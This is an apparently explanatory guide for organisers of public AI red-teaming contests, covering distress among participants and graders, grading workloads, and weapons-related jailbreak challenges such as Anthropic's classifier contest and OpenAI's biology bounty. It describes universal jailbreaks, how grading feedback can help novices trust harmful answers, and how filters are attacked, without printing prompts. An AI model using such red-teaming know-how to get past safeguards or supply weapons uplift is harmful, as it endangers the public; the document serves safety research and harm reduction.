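*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, so colleagues looked after each other or put up with the distress. Interviewees found images and video particularly hard, especially when they had to label large amounts of graphic or pornographic material. The study used no clinical measures, and it covers labelling as well as adversarial testing.

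Its most useful finding for organisers is about who gets the worst tasks. Red teamers were often students, interns or recent graduates. One interviewee said that her managers had gradually moved the testing of pornographic content from men to women, after men complained of its effects on them and managers came to see women as more "stable". This is one person's account of one workplace, but something similar could easily happen at a contest. Organisers need graders who understand the slurs in submissions, so they might give all the racist submissions to graders from the groups being insulted.

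The South Korean study by Kim and colleagues is still the one that most resembles a public event. It measured distress before and after a single session, so it is better evidence about short exposure than any survey of moderators, but only for people whom the content targets.

### Whether the findings apply to a short event

Participants and graders have very different experiences, and in several ways graders are more like moderators.

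| | Professional moderator | Contest participant | Contest grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Often two to four hours of distressing material a day, for months or years | A few hours, once | Possibly a full day or two of reading |
| Choice | Often unable to skip an item | Can change task, perhaps losing points | Reads whatever arrives in the categories accepted |
| Anticipation | Varies, because some queues mix harmless and disturbing posts | Knows the task, but the model may stray from it | Knows the category, but not how bad each item will be |
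| Medium | Text, images and video | Usually text | Usually text |
| Victims | Often real | Usually invented, but insults can target the reader | Usually invented, but insults can target the reader |
| Who asked for the content | Somebody else | The participant | A participant |

Moderators see far more distressing content than contestants do. The international moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues surveyed spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content, or about 700 hours over a working year. A contestant who attends one three-hour session gets roughly one day's worth. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, only daily exposure was associated with higher distress. It would therefore be wrong to expect the same percentage of contestants as moderators to develop symptoms.

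Moderator surveys can't rule out harm from the first few hours, though. Gauthier and colleagues recruited only people who had done the job for at least three months, and the moderators at TaskUs had worked there for two months on average when Savio and colleagues first surveyed them. Both studies missed anyone who quit in the first week. Moderators also told Spence and colleagues that, after the initial shock, they learned over several months to shut down their emotions. Contest participants don't have those months to adjust to the shock, although shutting down emotions may itself be harmful.

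A short contest also lacks many of the conditions that make moderation miserable, such as insecure pay, quotas and the prospect of doing the same work every day. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of distressing content and symptoms, perhaps because nearly all the moderators had similar hours. But moderators who thought their workplace cared less about wellness tended to be more depressed. If working conditions cause much of the harm, a well-run contest should be considerably safer than moderation work.

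Choosing the work and knowing what to expect probably help protect people, but moderators had some choice and some warning too. TaskUs, for example, tells applicants what the work involves and hires only people who agree to do it. Moderators elsewhere may depend on their wages, which makes quitting harder than leaving a contest. Being free to switch tasks probably protects contestants better than having agreed to take part, because they can still switch after they learn how the content affects them.

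Contestants should also find it easier to cope with invented victims. One moderator told Spence and colleagues about trying to think of abuse material as something like a television series, to avoid remembering that it had happened to real people. Another felt responsible for a child in the material and found it hard to stay detached. Contestants don't need to pretend that the victims a chatbot describes are fictional, and they have nobody to rescue. But a Muslim participant who reads a page of abuse about Muslims is a real target, even if the model invented every sentence. Encouragement to self-harm is just as real for someone tempted to follow it.

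Contests could be worse for participants than moderation because contestants write the requests themselves. Moderators can blame whoever posted the material, whereas contestants may be uncomfortable at how good they are at eliciting it. But contestants also know they are helping to get a fault fixed, and some of Kim's participants left with a sense of agency. The evidence for lasting guilt comes mainly from interviews with professional red teamers, so it is a reason to ask contestants how they feel afterwards, but not to assume they will feel guilty.

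Most adults who spend a few hours eliciting harmful text will probably have no more than brief distress. The main reason to think so is that they are exposed to far less harmful material than professional moderators, but this is an inference, because none of the moderator surveys followed people after a single session. There is less reason to expect only brief distress among graders, because a two-day contest could expose them to more distressing material per day than many professional moderators see.

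### People for whom a short session may matter

Average effects are a poor guide to the risk for unusually vulnerable people. The clearest example is people whom the content targets, because Kim and colleagues observed distress in them after 45 minutes. People with a history of trauma are probably vulnerable too. Spence and DeMarco cite a review of legal professionals that linked a personal history of trauma to secondary trauma from clients' cases. A contestant who has survived abuse or lost a relative to suicide might react in the same way to a chatbot's account of either, even in a short session.

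Current mental health probably matters too. In Gauthier's Seattle sample, frequent negative thoughts, such as feeling that nobody understands you, predicted worse PTSD and depression symptoms three months later, as did avoiding problems or using alcohol to cope. The sample mixed moderators, data labellers and support workers, but people who are already depressed or under heavy stress seem unlikely to be safer at a contest. They may also be the least likely to ask for help, and organisers can't identify them by sight.

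There is almost no evidence about teenagers. The moderators in these surveys and the red teamers in Ren's interviews were all adults. This is a good reason to be cautious with minors and not to tell parents that research has found such events safe for their children.

A short event may also add to hundreds of earlier exposures to harmful material. Professional moderators and red teamers are likely to enjoy these contests and be good at them, and some will attend after a week of similar work. The organisers' staff may have spent days testing the challenges beforehand. For these people, the relevant exposure includes everything they read before the event.

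### What Ashby can expect

The Ashby organisers start with the graders. All 15 will work six hours a day for two days, in three-hour shifts. If they read distressing material the whole time, their daily exposure will be about twice the average among Gauthier's international moderators. Their actual exposure will be lower, because the private data challenge uses invented records and graders will sometimes have nothing to read, but the organisers had assumed that graders would be at less risk than anyone else at the event.

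The Ashby organisers next estimate how many participants might need support. They guess that 60 of the adults who try the hate speech challenge will belong to a group it targets. If a quarter of them reacted badly enough to need follow-up, as in Kim's study, that would be 15 people. Kim's study had only 20 participants, so the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent, or between five and 29 people at Ashby. The organisers plan for 15 but expect fewer, because the South Korean participants had to elicit stereotypes about themselves and Ashby's can choose another task.

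The two students who have been testing the challenges for weeks have read more abuse than any participant will, so the organisers also take both off the hate speech challenge and ask the counsellor on the panel to speak to them privately. Finally, they add a short, voluntary mood questionnaire to the plan for the ethics board. Participants and graders would fill it in before the event, straight afterwards and a week later, so that the next organiser has better evidence than research about moderators.

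## Protecting participants, graders and bystanders during the event

Choices that the organisers make weeks before anyone arrives at Ashby will partly determine how many people there need the counsellor. Nearly every protective measure takes time or money, and some also hide the flaws that the event is meant to find.

### Choosing subjects and media

AI Village originally wanted to test image generators at DEF CON 31. At its demonstration the year before, visitors had asked for pictures much larger than the models could handle, and the grotesque results disturbed some of them. The group's account suggests that there was a limit to what even a forewarned participant could take, and expresses a wish not to find it. The group dropped images, so the contest could not find flaws in image generators, which had excited people far more than language models when planning began.

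The organisers also avoided common triggers and required every challenge to suit teenagers. Leaving a subject out protects graders and bystanders as well as participants, even if nobody reads the warnings. But it also limits the findings more than other protections do. An event that excludes the subject of suicide, for example, can't test how a model answers someone who is suicidal, so a smaller group of vetted adults would have to do that instead.

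The organisers asked DEF CON for an exception to the conference's ban on hate speech, citing AI red teamers and a research paper by Anthropic. DEF CON told them to get some AI companies on board first. The main drawback of asking is delay, and an exception means that the conference won't expel participants for doing what the organisers asked. But a host's approval doesn't replace a safety review. DEF CON asked for the companies' support, which has little to do with how well an organiser looks after people.

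### How an image contest protected people

Other organisers have allowed image generation. Adversarial Nibbler, an online contest that opened in July 2023, asked volunteers to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce sexual, violent, hateful or stereotyped pictures. In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 of them made 1,518 submissions (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). Each prompt produced up to 12 images, so participants could see several gory pictures at once without having typed anything gruesome.

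Participants mostly got advice. According to *DataPerf* (2022), the organisers suggested working in short stretches, taking breaks and talking to teammates. They also opened a chat channel to the organisers and linked to a guide for journalists who handle traumatic images. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, add that the organisers encouraged people to stop if they felt uncomfortable. These measures took the organisers almost no effort and probably didn't affect the findings, but they left participants to look after themselves.

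The organisers also limited participants to 50 sets of images a day, to avoid overloading the system and to encourage creativity. This would have been a weak safeguard anyway, since 50 sets can contain 600 images. The limit apparently did not hold for everyone, because one participant tried about 7,161 prompts in the first round, when 50 sets a day for 102 days would have allowed only 5,100.

The contest's best safeguard was that participants didn't have to judge one another's images. Contests on the same platform usually ask participants to do this, but Quaye and colleagues thought it would be unethical to require it here. Instead, they hired 14 professional raters with safety training and access to support, and blurred each image until the rater clicked on it. Five raters judged each submission, and each took just over five minutes. Checking the submissions from 88 people therefore took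 about 630 hours, or an average of 45 hours per rater. Other organisers can't copy all of the raters' protections, because the contest's proposal, *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), treats the procedures as internal to Google.

Using professionals also affected the findings. Participants labelled 407 of their submissions as stereotypes or bias. At least one of the five raters used that label for 150 submissions, and a majority used it for only three. The raters may have been right about some of these, but Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. A varied crowd is also most useful for spotting stereotypes. Aroyo and Smith-Loud describe a later round aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, in which some participants thought a picture of a cat's eye might be unsafe because people there associate cats with witchcraft. A rater elsewhere would probably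 have considered the picture harmless.

### Testing the models beforehand

AI Village discovered the kidnapping story through trial events, with people in the room. A safer way to look for such surprises is to have software send each model thousands of ordinary messages, then have staff read the replies that a filter flags and a random sample of the rest.

A model that gives no alarming replies in testing may still give some during the event. If a fraction p of replies are alarming, the chance of seeing none in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for medical side effects that no patient in a trial has had. The upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 3/n, provided that n is more than about 30. A model that gives 1,000 acceptable replies in a row could therefore still produce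 an alarming one up to 0.3 per cent of the time. AI Village's trial at Howard University generated about 10,000 outputs in an hour. At that pace, 0.3 per cent would be 30 alarming replies an hour, and participants who are attacking the model will see more.

The software costs little to run, but somebody has to read the worst replies. If a model produces harmful replies, the organiser can replace it or add a filter. This protects participants but removes a real flaw from the contest, so the organiser should report the flaw to the model owner separately.

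### Arranging the room

Bystanders can't close a conversation on someone else's screen, so the room's layout has to protect them. At DEF CON 31 everyone used secured laptops, because AI Village wanted to reduce the temptation to publish flaws before the companies had fixed them. Supplying the laptops also lets an organiser fit privacy filters and decide which way the screens face. An organiser can put the harshest challenges in a separate room, tell volunteers and cleaners what is in there, and keep outputs off any public scoreboard. If the models produce audio, participants need headphones. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that content moderators have found distressing media much harder to bear with the sound on.

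These arrangements take up space and equipment, so fewer people can take part. They also make it harder for participants to learn what works by watching their neighbours, which may reduce the number of flaws that beginners find.

### Time limits, opt-outs and briefings

Participants at DEF CON 31 had 50 minutes each, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. In Kim and colleagues' 45-minute sessions, most participants struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success, so a short session ends just as many people are getting good. Two short sessions with a proper break between them would recover some of the findings lost by stopping then, but nobody has tested whether the break reduces distress.

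An organiser can also limit the length of each conversation. AI Village recommends this for easier challenges because it makes people try more ideas. Conversations at DEF CON 31 averaged about ten turns, and those that graders accepted averaged just under nine. A limit might spare participants from watching a model get steadily nastier, and it would give graders less to read. But it would hide any failure that appears only after a long exchange.

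Opting out has to be easy enough that people do it. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped, and one participant ended the task ten minutes early. They also screened applicants with a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. They turned away seven who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and told them about counselling. A public event could do the same, but it would need someone qualified to interpret the answers and would have to store applicants' health information. Screening would also exclude some of the people most likely to recognise a harmful answer. For most contests, letting people privately decline particular subjects seems better.

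Scoring can also make the work less unpleasant. One of the South Korean participants failed in every attack and felt ashamed of repeatedly inviting a chatbot to call him inferior. Kim and colleagues suggest counting good answers, as well as bad ones, as achievements. Participants would then have something to show for a failed attack, and the model owner would get examples of answers that the targeted group finds helpful. The organiser would have to keep the reward small, or people would overwhelm the graders with easy refusals.

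A briefing should explain how to interpret a chatbot's output as well as what participants will do. One participant said of the model's insults that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because its training data came from society at large. Several others wondered whether the output reflected what people privately thought. Kim and colleagues recommend teaching participants beforehand how models produce biased text, and cite research in which knowing this reduced the psychological effects of exposure. Their 20-minute introduction included sample attacks on unrelated subjects. The samples helped beginners, but most participants kept them open and adapted them, so giving everyone the same examples is likely to reduce the variety of participants' findings.

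### Helping people during the event

In the South Korean study, researchers trained in counselling psychology watched every session for signs of distress and could stop it. Matching that in a room of 75 people would take many counsellors, and some participants might hold back if they felt watched. It would be cheaper to train a few floor staff to check on people and to have a counsellor in a quiet room nearby. The counsellor should be independent of the organiser and promise confidentiality, because moderators have avoided counselling for fear that their employer would hear what they said.

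*When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends that red teamers also borrow from actors, who use "de-roling" to separate themselves from a character after a performance and debriefing to talk about how it felt. Kim and colleagues ended their sessions with a breathing exercise and a debriefing, but did not test whether either helped. These measures take only a few minutes and don't affect the findings, so an organiser might as well offer them. But imagining bulletproof glass seemed just as sensible and did not hold up when researchers tested it, so an organiser shouldn't treat these measures as a reason to run a harsher challenge.

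### Protecting graders

The ratio of one grader to five participants comes from the Howard trial, where each challenge allowed one message and one reply. DEF CON 31 allowed full conversations, so a typical submission was several times longer. If its seven judges shared the 6,384 submissions equally, each judged 912 conversations. An organiser who allows long conversations should treat the one-to-five ratio as a minimum.

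At Howard, AI Village found that one person could sort the submissions but final grades needed a second opinion. Adding a second grader doubles the number of people exposed to each text. A reasonable compromise is to send the second grader only the submissions the first would accept, plus a sample of those the first rejected.

Graders can also read less of each submission. Kim and colleagues had participants mark the decisive part of each conversation. A grader could start there and stop once the answer was clear. Some submissions will still need a full reading, because an apparent insult may turn out to be a quotation or a joke in context.

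Organisers should limit how long anyone reads outputs in a day and rotate graders between harsh and mild subjects. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites a similar recommendation for social workers, whose managers can vary their cases to prevent compassion fatigue. Rotation requires more graders, may delay participants' results and may make grades less consistent. Adversarial Nibbler checked consistency by including test items with known answers as 10 per cent of each rater's work. Organisers could use the same method to detect when a grader's accuracy is falling during the day, and send that person home.

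Graders should take their breaks together so they can talk to each other. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a survey of moderators in which talking to colleagues and having mental health services available were each associated with lower distress. Using those services was not associated with lower distress, perhaps because the most distressed moderators were the ones who used them. Shared breaks take some paid time, but they may help graders more than the phone number of a support line.

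### When software can replace a human reader

Software can grade a challenge without anyone reading the conversation if success can be checked exactly, for example by finding a planted record or a wrong sum in the output. This doesn't make the findings less reliable. Grading hate speech and self-harm challenges depends on what a passage means, which software may misclassify.

Adversarial Nibbler compared its raters' judgements with those of classifiers, programs that label content as safe or unsafe. Of the images that raters judged unsafe, the classifiers caught 99.5 per cent of the sexual ones but only 59 per cent of the violent ones. They did worst on the subjects that depend most on context, catching 30 per cent of the hateful images and 24 per cent of the stereotyped ones, although these figures are rough because there were so few such images. They also passed as safe more than two-thirds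 of the prompts that raters considered unsafe.

This was a hard test for the classifiers, which date from 2023, because participants had tried to make their prompts look innocent. Current language models would probably do better. But participants at an elicitation event submit outputs that have already got past the model owner's filters, and similar software is likely to miss some of the same things. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, points out that people make mistakes too. On the test items in Adversarial Nibbler, raters gave the expected answer 92 per cent of the time for images and 82 per cent for prompts.

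In the harsher challenges, software is most useful for organising the queue. It can remove duplicates, warn graders about the worst submissions and divide those evenly among them. It shouldn't reject submissions on its own unless graders regularly check a sample of its rejections. Otherwise the contest will systematically miss subtle failures that only a person would have noticed.

### What it means that nobody asked for the therapist

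None of the roughly 2,200 participants at DEF CON 31 asked for AI Village's therapist. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of requests is 3/2,200, or about one for every 730 participants. The organisers could reasonably expect a rate no higher than this if they ran the same event again with similar people.

The rate of distress could be much higher, because not everyone in distress asks for help. To see the therapist, a participant would have had to give up part of a 50-minute session and admit to a stranger that a chatbot had upset them. Nobody knows what share of distressed people would do so. If one in ten would, the upper limit on distress is 1.4 per cent, or about 30 people at DEF CON 31, but if only one in a hundred would, it is nearly 14 per cent, or about 300 people.

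The two measures can give very different results, as they did in the South Korean study. Despite the five worrying reactions, none of the 20 participants reported sustained distress, even though the researchers offered free counselling contacts for a week afterwards. The reactions may have faded, or people may have kept quiet. Even if everyone was honest, zero cases among 20 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent.

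People who monitor the safety of medicines have a similar problem, because many patients never report side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed people. AI Village waited for people to come forward during the event, so it would have missed a nightmare a week later. Its result is useful for predicting how busy a therapist will be, but it is weak evidence that nobody was upset.

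Organisers would get a better measure by surveying everyone three times. Just before the event, participants would rate their distress from 0 to 100, as participants in the South Korean study did, and complete the CORE-10 questionnaire. Straight afterwards, they would rate their distress again and say whether they had seen anything they wished they hadn't and, if so, in which challenge. Two weeks later, they would repeat the CORE-10 and answer a question about unwanted thoughts of the event. The CORE-10 covers the previous week, so the repeat would pick up problems that had lasted beyond the first few days.

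The first survey is essential because some people will already be distressed when they arrive. The last survey is the hardest to get back, and the people who ignore it may be the ones who least want to be reminded of the event. Follow-up messages and a small payment would help. The surveys can't be completely anonymous, because the CORE-10 asks about plans to end one's life and somebody qualified must be able to contact anyone who reports them. Some participants will be less honest as a result, but that is better than collecting such an answer and being unable to act on it.

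### Ashby's arrangements

The organisers' estimate of 850 submissions is far too low. They based it on the number of submissions per person at DEF CON 31, where people had 50 minutes, but Ashby's participants would have three hours. At the same pace, they would make about 3,070 submissions. The Howard trial's rate of 300 submissions an hour would give a similar total of 3,600 over Ashby's 12 hours. At 10,000 outputs an hour, the models would also produce about 120,000 in total, far too many for anyone to read in full.

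If each submission takes five minutes, as in Adversarial Nibbler, reading 3,070 of them twice would take 512 hours. The 15 graders have 180 hours between them. The organisers also want to halve each grader's reading to three hours a day, which leaves only 90. They get below that by adding four measures, one after another:

| Measure added | Submissions for graders | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
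| None: three hours of testing, and two graders read everything | 3,070 | 512 |
| Cut testing to 90 minutes per person | 1,535 | 256 |
| Limit each person to three submissions | 900 | 150 |
| Let software check the private data challenge | 600 | 100 |
| Use a second grader only when the first accepts | 600 | 71 |

The last two rows assume that a third of submissions are for the private data challenge and that 42 per cent pass the first grading, the same share that graders accepted at DEF CON 31. The 19 spare hours leave time for slow readings and for checking some rejections. Participants will find fewer flaws in 90 minutes than in three hours, but the limit on submissions should have a smaller effect, because the model owners will still receive unsubmitted conversations.

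Each three-hour shift now has two 45-minute sessions with a 25-minute break between them. The rest of the time goes to the surveys, a 20-minute briefing and a debriefing. Half the graders read while the others rest or help at the registration desk, and they swap every 45 minutes. The private data challenge has its own room, where the 16- and 17-year-olds will stay. In the other room, participants sit with their backs to the wall and have filters on their screens. The counsellor will speak briefly to every adult at the end of the shift, so that nobody has to ask.

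The organisers also move the final questionnaire from one week to two weeks after the event. Adults who have agreed to both the private data and hate speech challenges can let the organisers choose at random which they try first. Everyone will rate their distress again at the break. Comparing those who started with hate speech to those who started with private data should show how much of any distress comes from the hate speech.

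If 200 of the 280 adults answer the final survey and none reports lasting trouble, the upper limit on the rate of lasting trouble will be 1.5 per cent for people like those who answered. The other 80 could still include everyone the event affected badly, so the counsellor will try to telephone them. The organisers send all these changes to the ethics board and open registration only after it approves them.

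## Handling weapons instructions and unsafe agent actions

Organisers have to limit who can get outputs that could help someone make a weapon, and what happens to those outputs afterwards. Most of this work has to be done before a model answers. Counsellors and screen filters protect participants from distress, but they don't reduce this risk. Agents create a similar problem because their harmful output may be an action that has already happened by the time anyone reads about it.

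### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogued the ways this can happen but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are.

Several of Bostrom's categories of information hazard apply to weapons challenges. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop alone, and sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something potent, even if it is already public. Would-be attackers have countless possible methods to consider, so narrowing the search helps them.

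A model's full answer to a weapons question is the obvious data hazard, but the questions can be hazardous too. Publishing a set of carefully chosen questions shows everyone which topics experts worry about. The fact that the answers are already online therefore does not fully justify a challenge.

Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. An organiser who drops a challenge should therefore do so quietly, without announcing how dangerous it was. Bostrom also describes people who become targets because of what they know, which is a reason not to name the graders of a weapons challenge.

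Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. If a chatbot makes up a recipe for a nerve agent, the recipe might injure whoever tries it, but it would not give them a weapon. Most contestants can't tell whether the answer they have is true or made up.

### How far models help novices

Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from an output. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published laboratory trial of uplift, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory, up to 39 four-hour sessions and a list of goals without instructions. About half, chosen at random, could use the web and the leading chatbots of summer 2025, without the chatbots' usual filters for dangerous answers. The rest had only the web.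 The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. This is weak reassurance, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with chatbots got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

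Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst case. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, although a real project would be harder, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The trial also concerned biology, so it provides little evidence about chemical weapons.

Computer-based studies avoid the low completion rates but measure a narrower set of skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices, 10 from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, on questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks. A large gain on such tasks would show that models help people plan and answer questions, but not that those people could do the work in a laboratory.

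Organisers therefore shouldn't assume either that one leaked answer would enable an attack or that it would be useless. Most novices would probably fail even with good instructions, but organisers can't control who reads a leaked answer, and some readers may not be novices.

### How grading can add danger

A successful contestant may leave with both a harmful answer, such as weapons instructions, and the jailbreak that produced it. Fixing the model usually makes the jailbreak useless, unless it also works on other companies' models, but the contestant still has the answer.

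Grading an answer can make it more dangerous. In the laboratory trial, chatbots often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and people with chatbots asked for the correct materials no more often than people without them. An expert grader who marks an answer as correct tells the contestant which suggestions to trust. Explaining why an answer failed is worse, because the contestant can then ask the model for the missing step.

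In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its model Claude that had new filters against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude graded each answer by checking whether enough details matched an answer from an internal model without safeguards. No human grader had to read thousands of answers, but the company had to produce and protect a set of unguarded answers. Anthropic acknowledged that contestants got quicker feedback than real attackers, who would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. A pass did not prove that an answer was true, since the attacked model and the internal one could have made the same mistake, but it would still have given a novice useful evidence.

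An organiser can avoid most of this by grading only whether the model complied with the request, not whether its answer was accurate. Contestants would learn only whether they had passed, preferably at the end of the session. The drawbacks are that some prizes will go to people who elicited confident but wrong answers, the model owner will learn less about how serious each failure is, and contestants will improve more slowly. If accuracy matters, the model owner's specialists can check a few answers privately on paper, but nobody should check a weapons answer by trying it.

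### Choosing a less dangerous task

The safest approach is to test the guardrail with a harmless stand-in. In the laboratory trial, for example, participants produced a virus that laboratories use to carry genes, in this case a gene for a glowing protein, so the researchers could study the skills involved without anyone making a pathogen.

A harmless substitute for a weapons question should test the same filtering method as the real question. Anthropic trains its filters on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. The company says the technique can be adapted to any topic and that it chose chemical weapons for the public contest. A model owner could therefore forbid a harmless topic, such as soap making, train a filter in the same way and let the public attack that filter. A jailbreak that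 extracts a soap recipe might also extract a weapons recipe, but participants would not need to test whether it does.

The model owner has to build the extra filter, which takes time and money. The results for soap may also not transfer to weapons. Models have usually learned to refuse weapons questions even without a filter, but not soap questions, so the stand-in will probably be easier to break. A few trusted testers would have to try the best soap jailbreaks on real weapons questions to find out whether they work there too. Sponsors may also find a contest about soap less exciting.

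If an organiser does use real questions, a fixed set is safer than letting contestants write their own. A specialist can check each question beforehand and leave out those whose answers would most help an attacker. Fixed questions also make it possible to define a universal jailbreak, since everyone has to get answers to the same questions. But the list draws attention to dangerous subjects, and a model owner may fix those particular failures while leaving similar ones in place.

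Public contests should use only models with guardrails. A model without them may simply answer the question, which shows what information it can provide but not whether a guardrail works. The drawback is that contestants take longer to succeed and many will fail.

### Limiting who sees and keeps the answer

Software can hide a dangerous answer from the contestant and show only that the model gave one. The contestant then can't improve a partial answer or challenge an unfair grade. The protection is also limited, because someone who has found a working jailbreak can use it on the same model after the event. Hiding the answer works well only if the version under test isn't available elsewhere or the model owner can block the jailbreak quickly. Anthropic, however, deliberately left its filters unchanged during its contest so that everybody attacked the same ones. An organiser who tests a model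 already on sale should send each successful jailbreak at once to the owner, who can then watch for it among ordinary users.

Secured devices would stop contestants from emailing or messaging transcripts to people outside the room. The laboratory trial issued its own laptops and phones and blocked email, messaging and chat, though mainly to stop participants from getting outside help. Secured devices cost money and rule out an ordinary online contest. Contestants could still memorise a short answer, or photograph a screen unless the organiser also collected their own phones.

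The organiser should give dangerous answers to one or two specialists instead of the general graders. This limits the number of people who could leak them, but specialists are scarce and results will be late if one falls ill. A volunteer grader who opens such an answer by mistake should stop reading and pass it to a specialist, without asking colleagues what they think.

Organisers should store the answer and the jailbreak separately, because the jailbreak stays useful for longer. The model owner needs the jailbreak until the repair is finished, and perhaps later to check that the flaw hasn't returned in a new model. The owner rarely needs the complete answer for that long, since a short description, such as "gave four of the six steps", is usually enough to show how badly the guardrail failed. The organiser can therefore delete the answer as soon as the owner has confirmed the finding, and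 keep an encrypted copy of the jailbreak for longer.

Deletion makes it harder for others to check the finding, and a contestant who loses a prize may want the evidence. A sensible compromise is to settle any appeals within a few days and then delete the material. The organiser must also deal with backups, graders' downloads and the model owner's logs, since deleting one copy achieves little if the owner keeps another indefinitely. Some material may be illegal to hold even briefly, in which case a deletion schedule doesn't help.

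### Three weapons contests

Recent contests on chemical and biological weapons have used very different designs.

| | Anthropic's public contest | HackAPrompt 2.0's CBRNE track | OpenAI's biology bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 3–10 February 2025 | Until 19 June 2025, after an extension | From September 2025, for one model at first and continuously since July 2026 |
| Who could enter | The public | The public | Vetted applicants |
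| Task | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Several challenges, including three for universal jailbreaks and a bonus round of 18 harmful requests | A fixed set of questions, ten of them in 2025 |
| Money | $55,000 paid | A prize pool of $65,000 | $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025, and $50,000 now |

Anthropic's contest attracted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The filters held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day and paid more than it had promised so that all four received something. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credits the variety of participants' techniques with strengthening the model's protection, but HackerOne helped run the contest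 and sells this kind of testing.

In Anthropic's open contest, all 339 people passed the first question, so hundreds of strangers obtained at least one answer that the grader considered detailed enough to be harmful. Anthropic could reasonably reply that these people gained little, because anyone who wanted the answers could probably have got them more easily elsewhere. Its ordinary products did not yet have the new filters, and in its automated tests jailbreaks worked 86 per cent of the time on a model without the filters and 4.4 per cent of the time on a model with them. This defence would not work for a contest that offered early access to a more capable model.

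The CBRNE track was at least as open, and broader. Learn Prompting's newsletter *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool* linked to the contest and didn't mention an application. In the bonus round, a solution counted for less if more people had found it. This is a clever way to get varied findings, but in a weapons contest it pays people to pursue requests that nobody else has managed to get answered. The same rule would be much easier to defend in a contest about stereotypes.

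OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) restricted who could take part and what they could disclose. OpenAI invited a list of trusted testers and accepted applications from others with experience of red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants gave their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Everyone admitted had to keep all prompts, answers and findings confidential, which limits what they can publish. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that worked on all ten questions and $10,000 for the first team that needed several prompts to do so.

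The permanent programme has some practical advantages over a single contest. OpenAI accepts applications continuously, so testers don't have to rush to meet a deadline, and it can change the model in scope as it releases new ones. People who applied to the previous programme needn't apply again. An organiser who also waives reapplication should recheck people from time to time, since their jobs, access to materials or loyalties may change.

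### Openness or vetting

One argument for opening these contests to the public is that attackers don't need anyone's approval. A contest that admits only people with suitable jobs may miss attacks that a persistent person without qualifications would try, and the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer. Anthropic's experience seems to support this, although its invited testers and the public attacked different versions of its filters. Before the public contest, Anthropic invited testers to attack an earlier version with ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The public found one in under a week. The earlier version also refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic had changed it to refuse fewer before the public contest.

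Vetting is mainly useful because it limits how many people see an answer, and the risk of a leak grows with that number. If each entrant has a probability q of misusing or leaking an answer, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of n entrants does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose q is one in a thousand. With 20 entrants the chance is about 2 per cent, but with 339 it is about 29 per cent. Nobody knows the true value of q, and most leaks would cause no harm, but a large group can pose a substantial risk even if most of its members are trustworthy. Good vetting should also make q smaller.

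Defenders of open contests can point out that a malicious person could attack the ordinary product alone and anonymously. The extra danger therefore comes only from what the contest adds. Prizes encourage people to solve problems they would otherwise have left alone, graders tell them when they have succeeded, and other contestants may share tips. An open contest without the feedback and sharing would be considerably safer.

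Vetting also has to check whether applicants are trustworthy. Specialists gain less from a dangerous answer than novices do, because they already know more, but they are better able to use it. A CV shows only that someone is competent, so references from supervisors would be more informative, although they favour people who already work in the field. Simple exclusions achieve little. Gray Swan's 2025 terms barred people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, which may have helped with sanctions compliance but would not have stopped a determined person with a false address.

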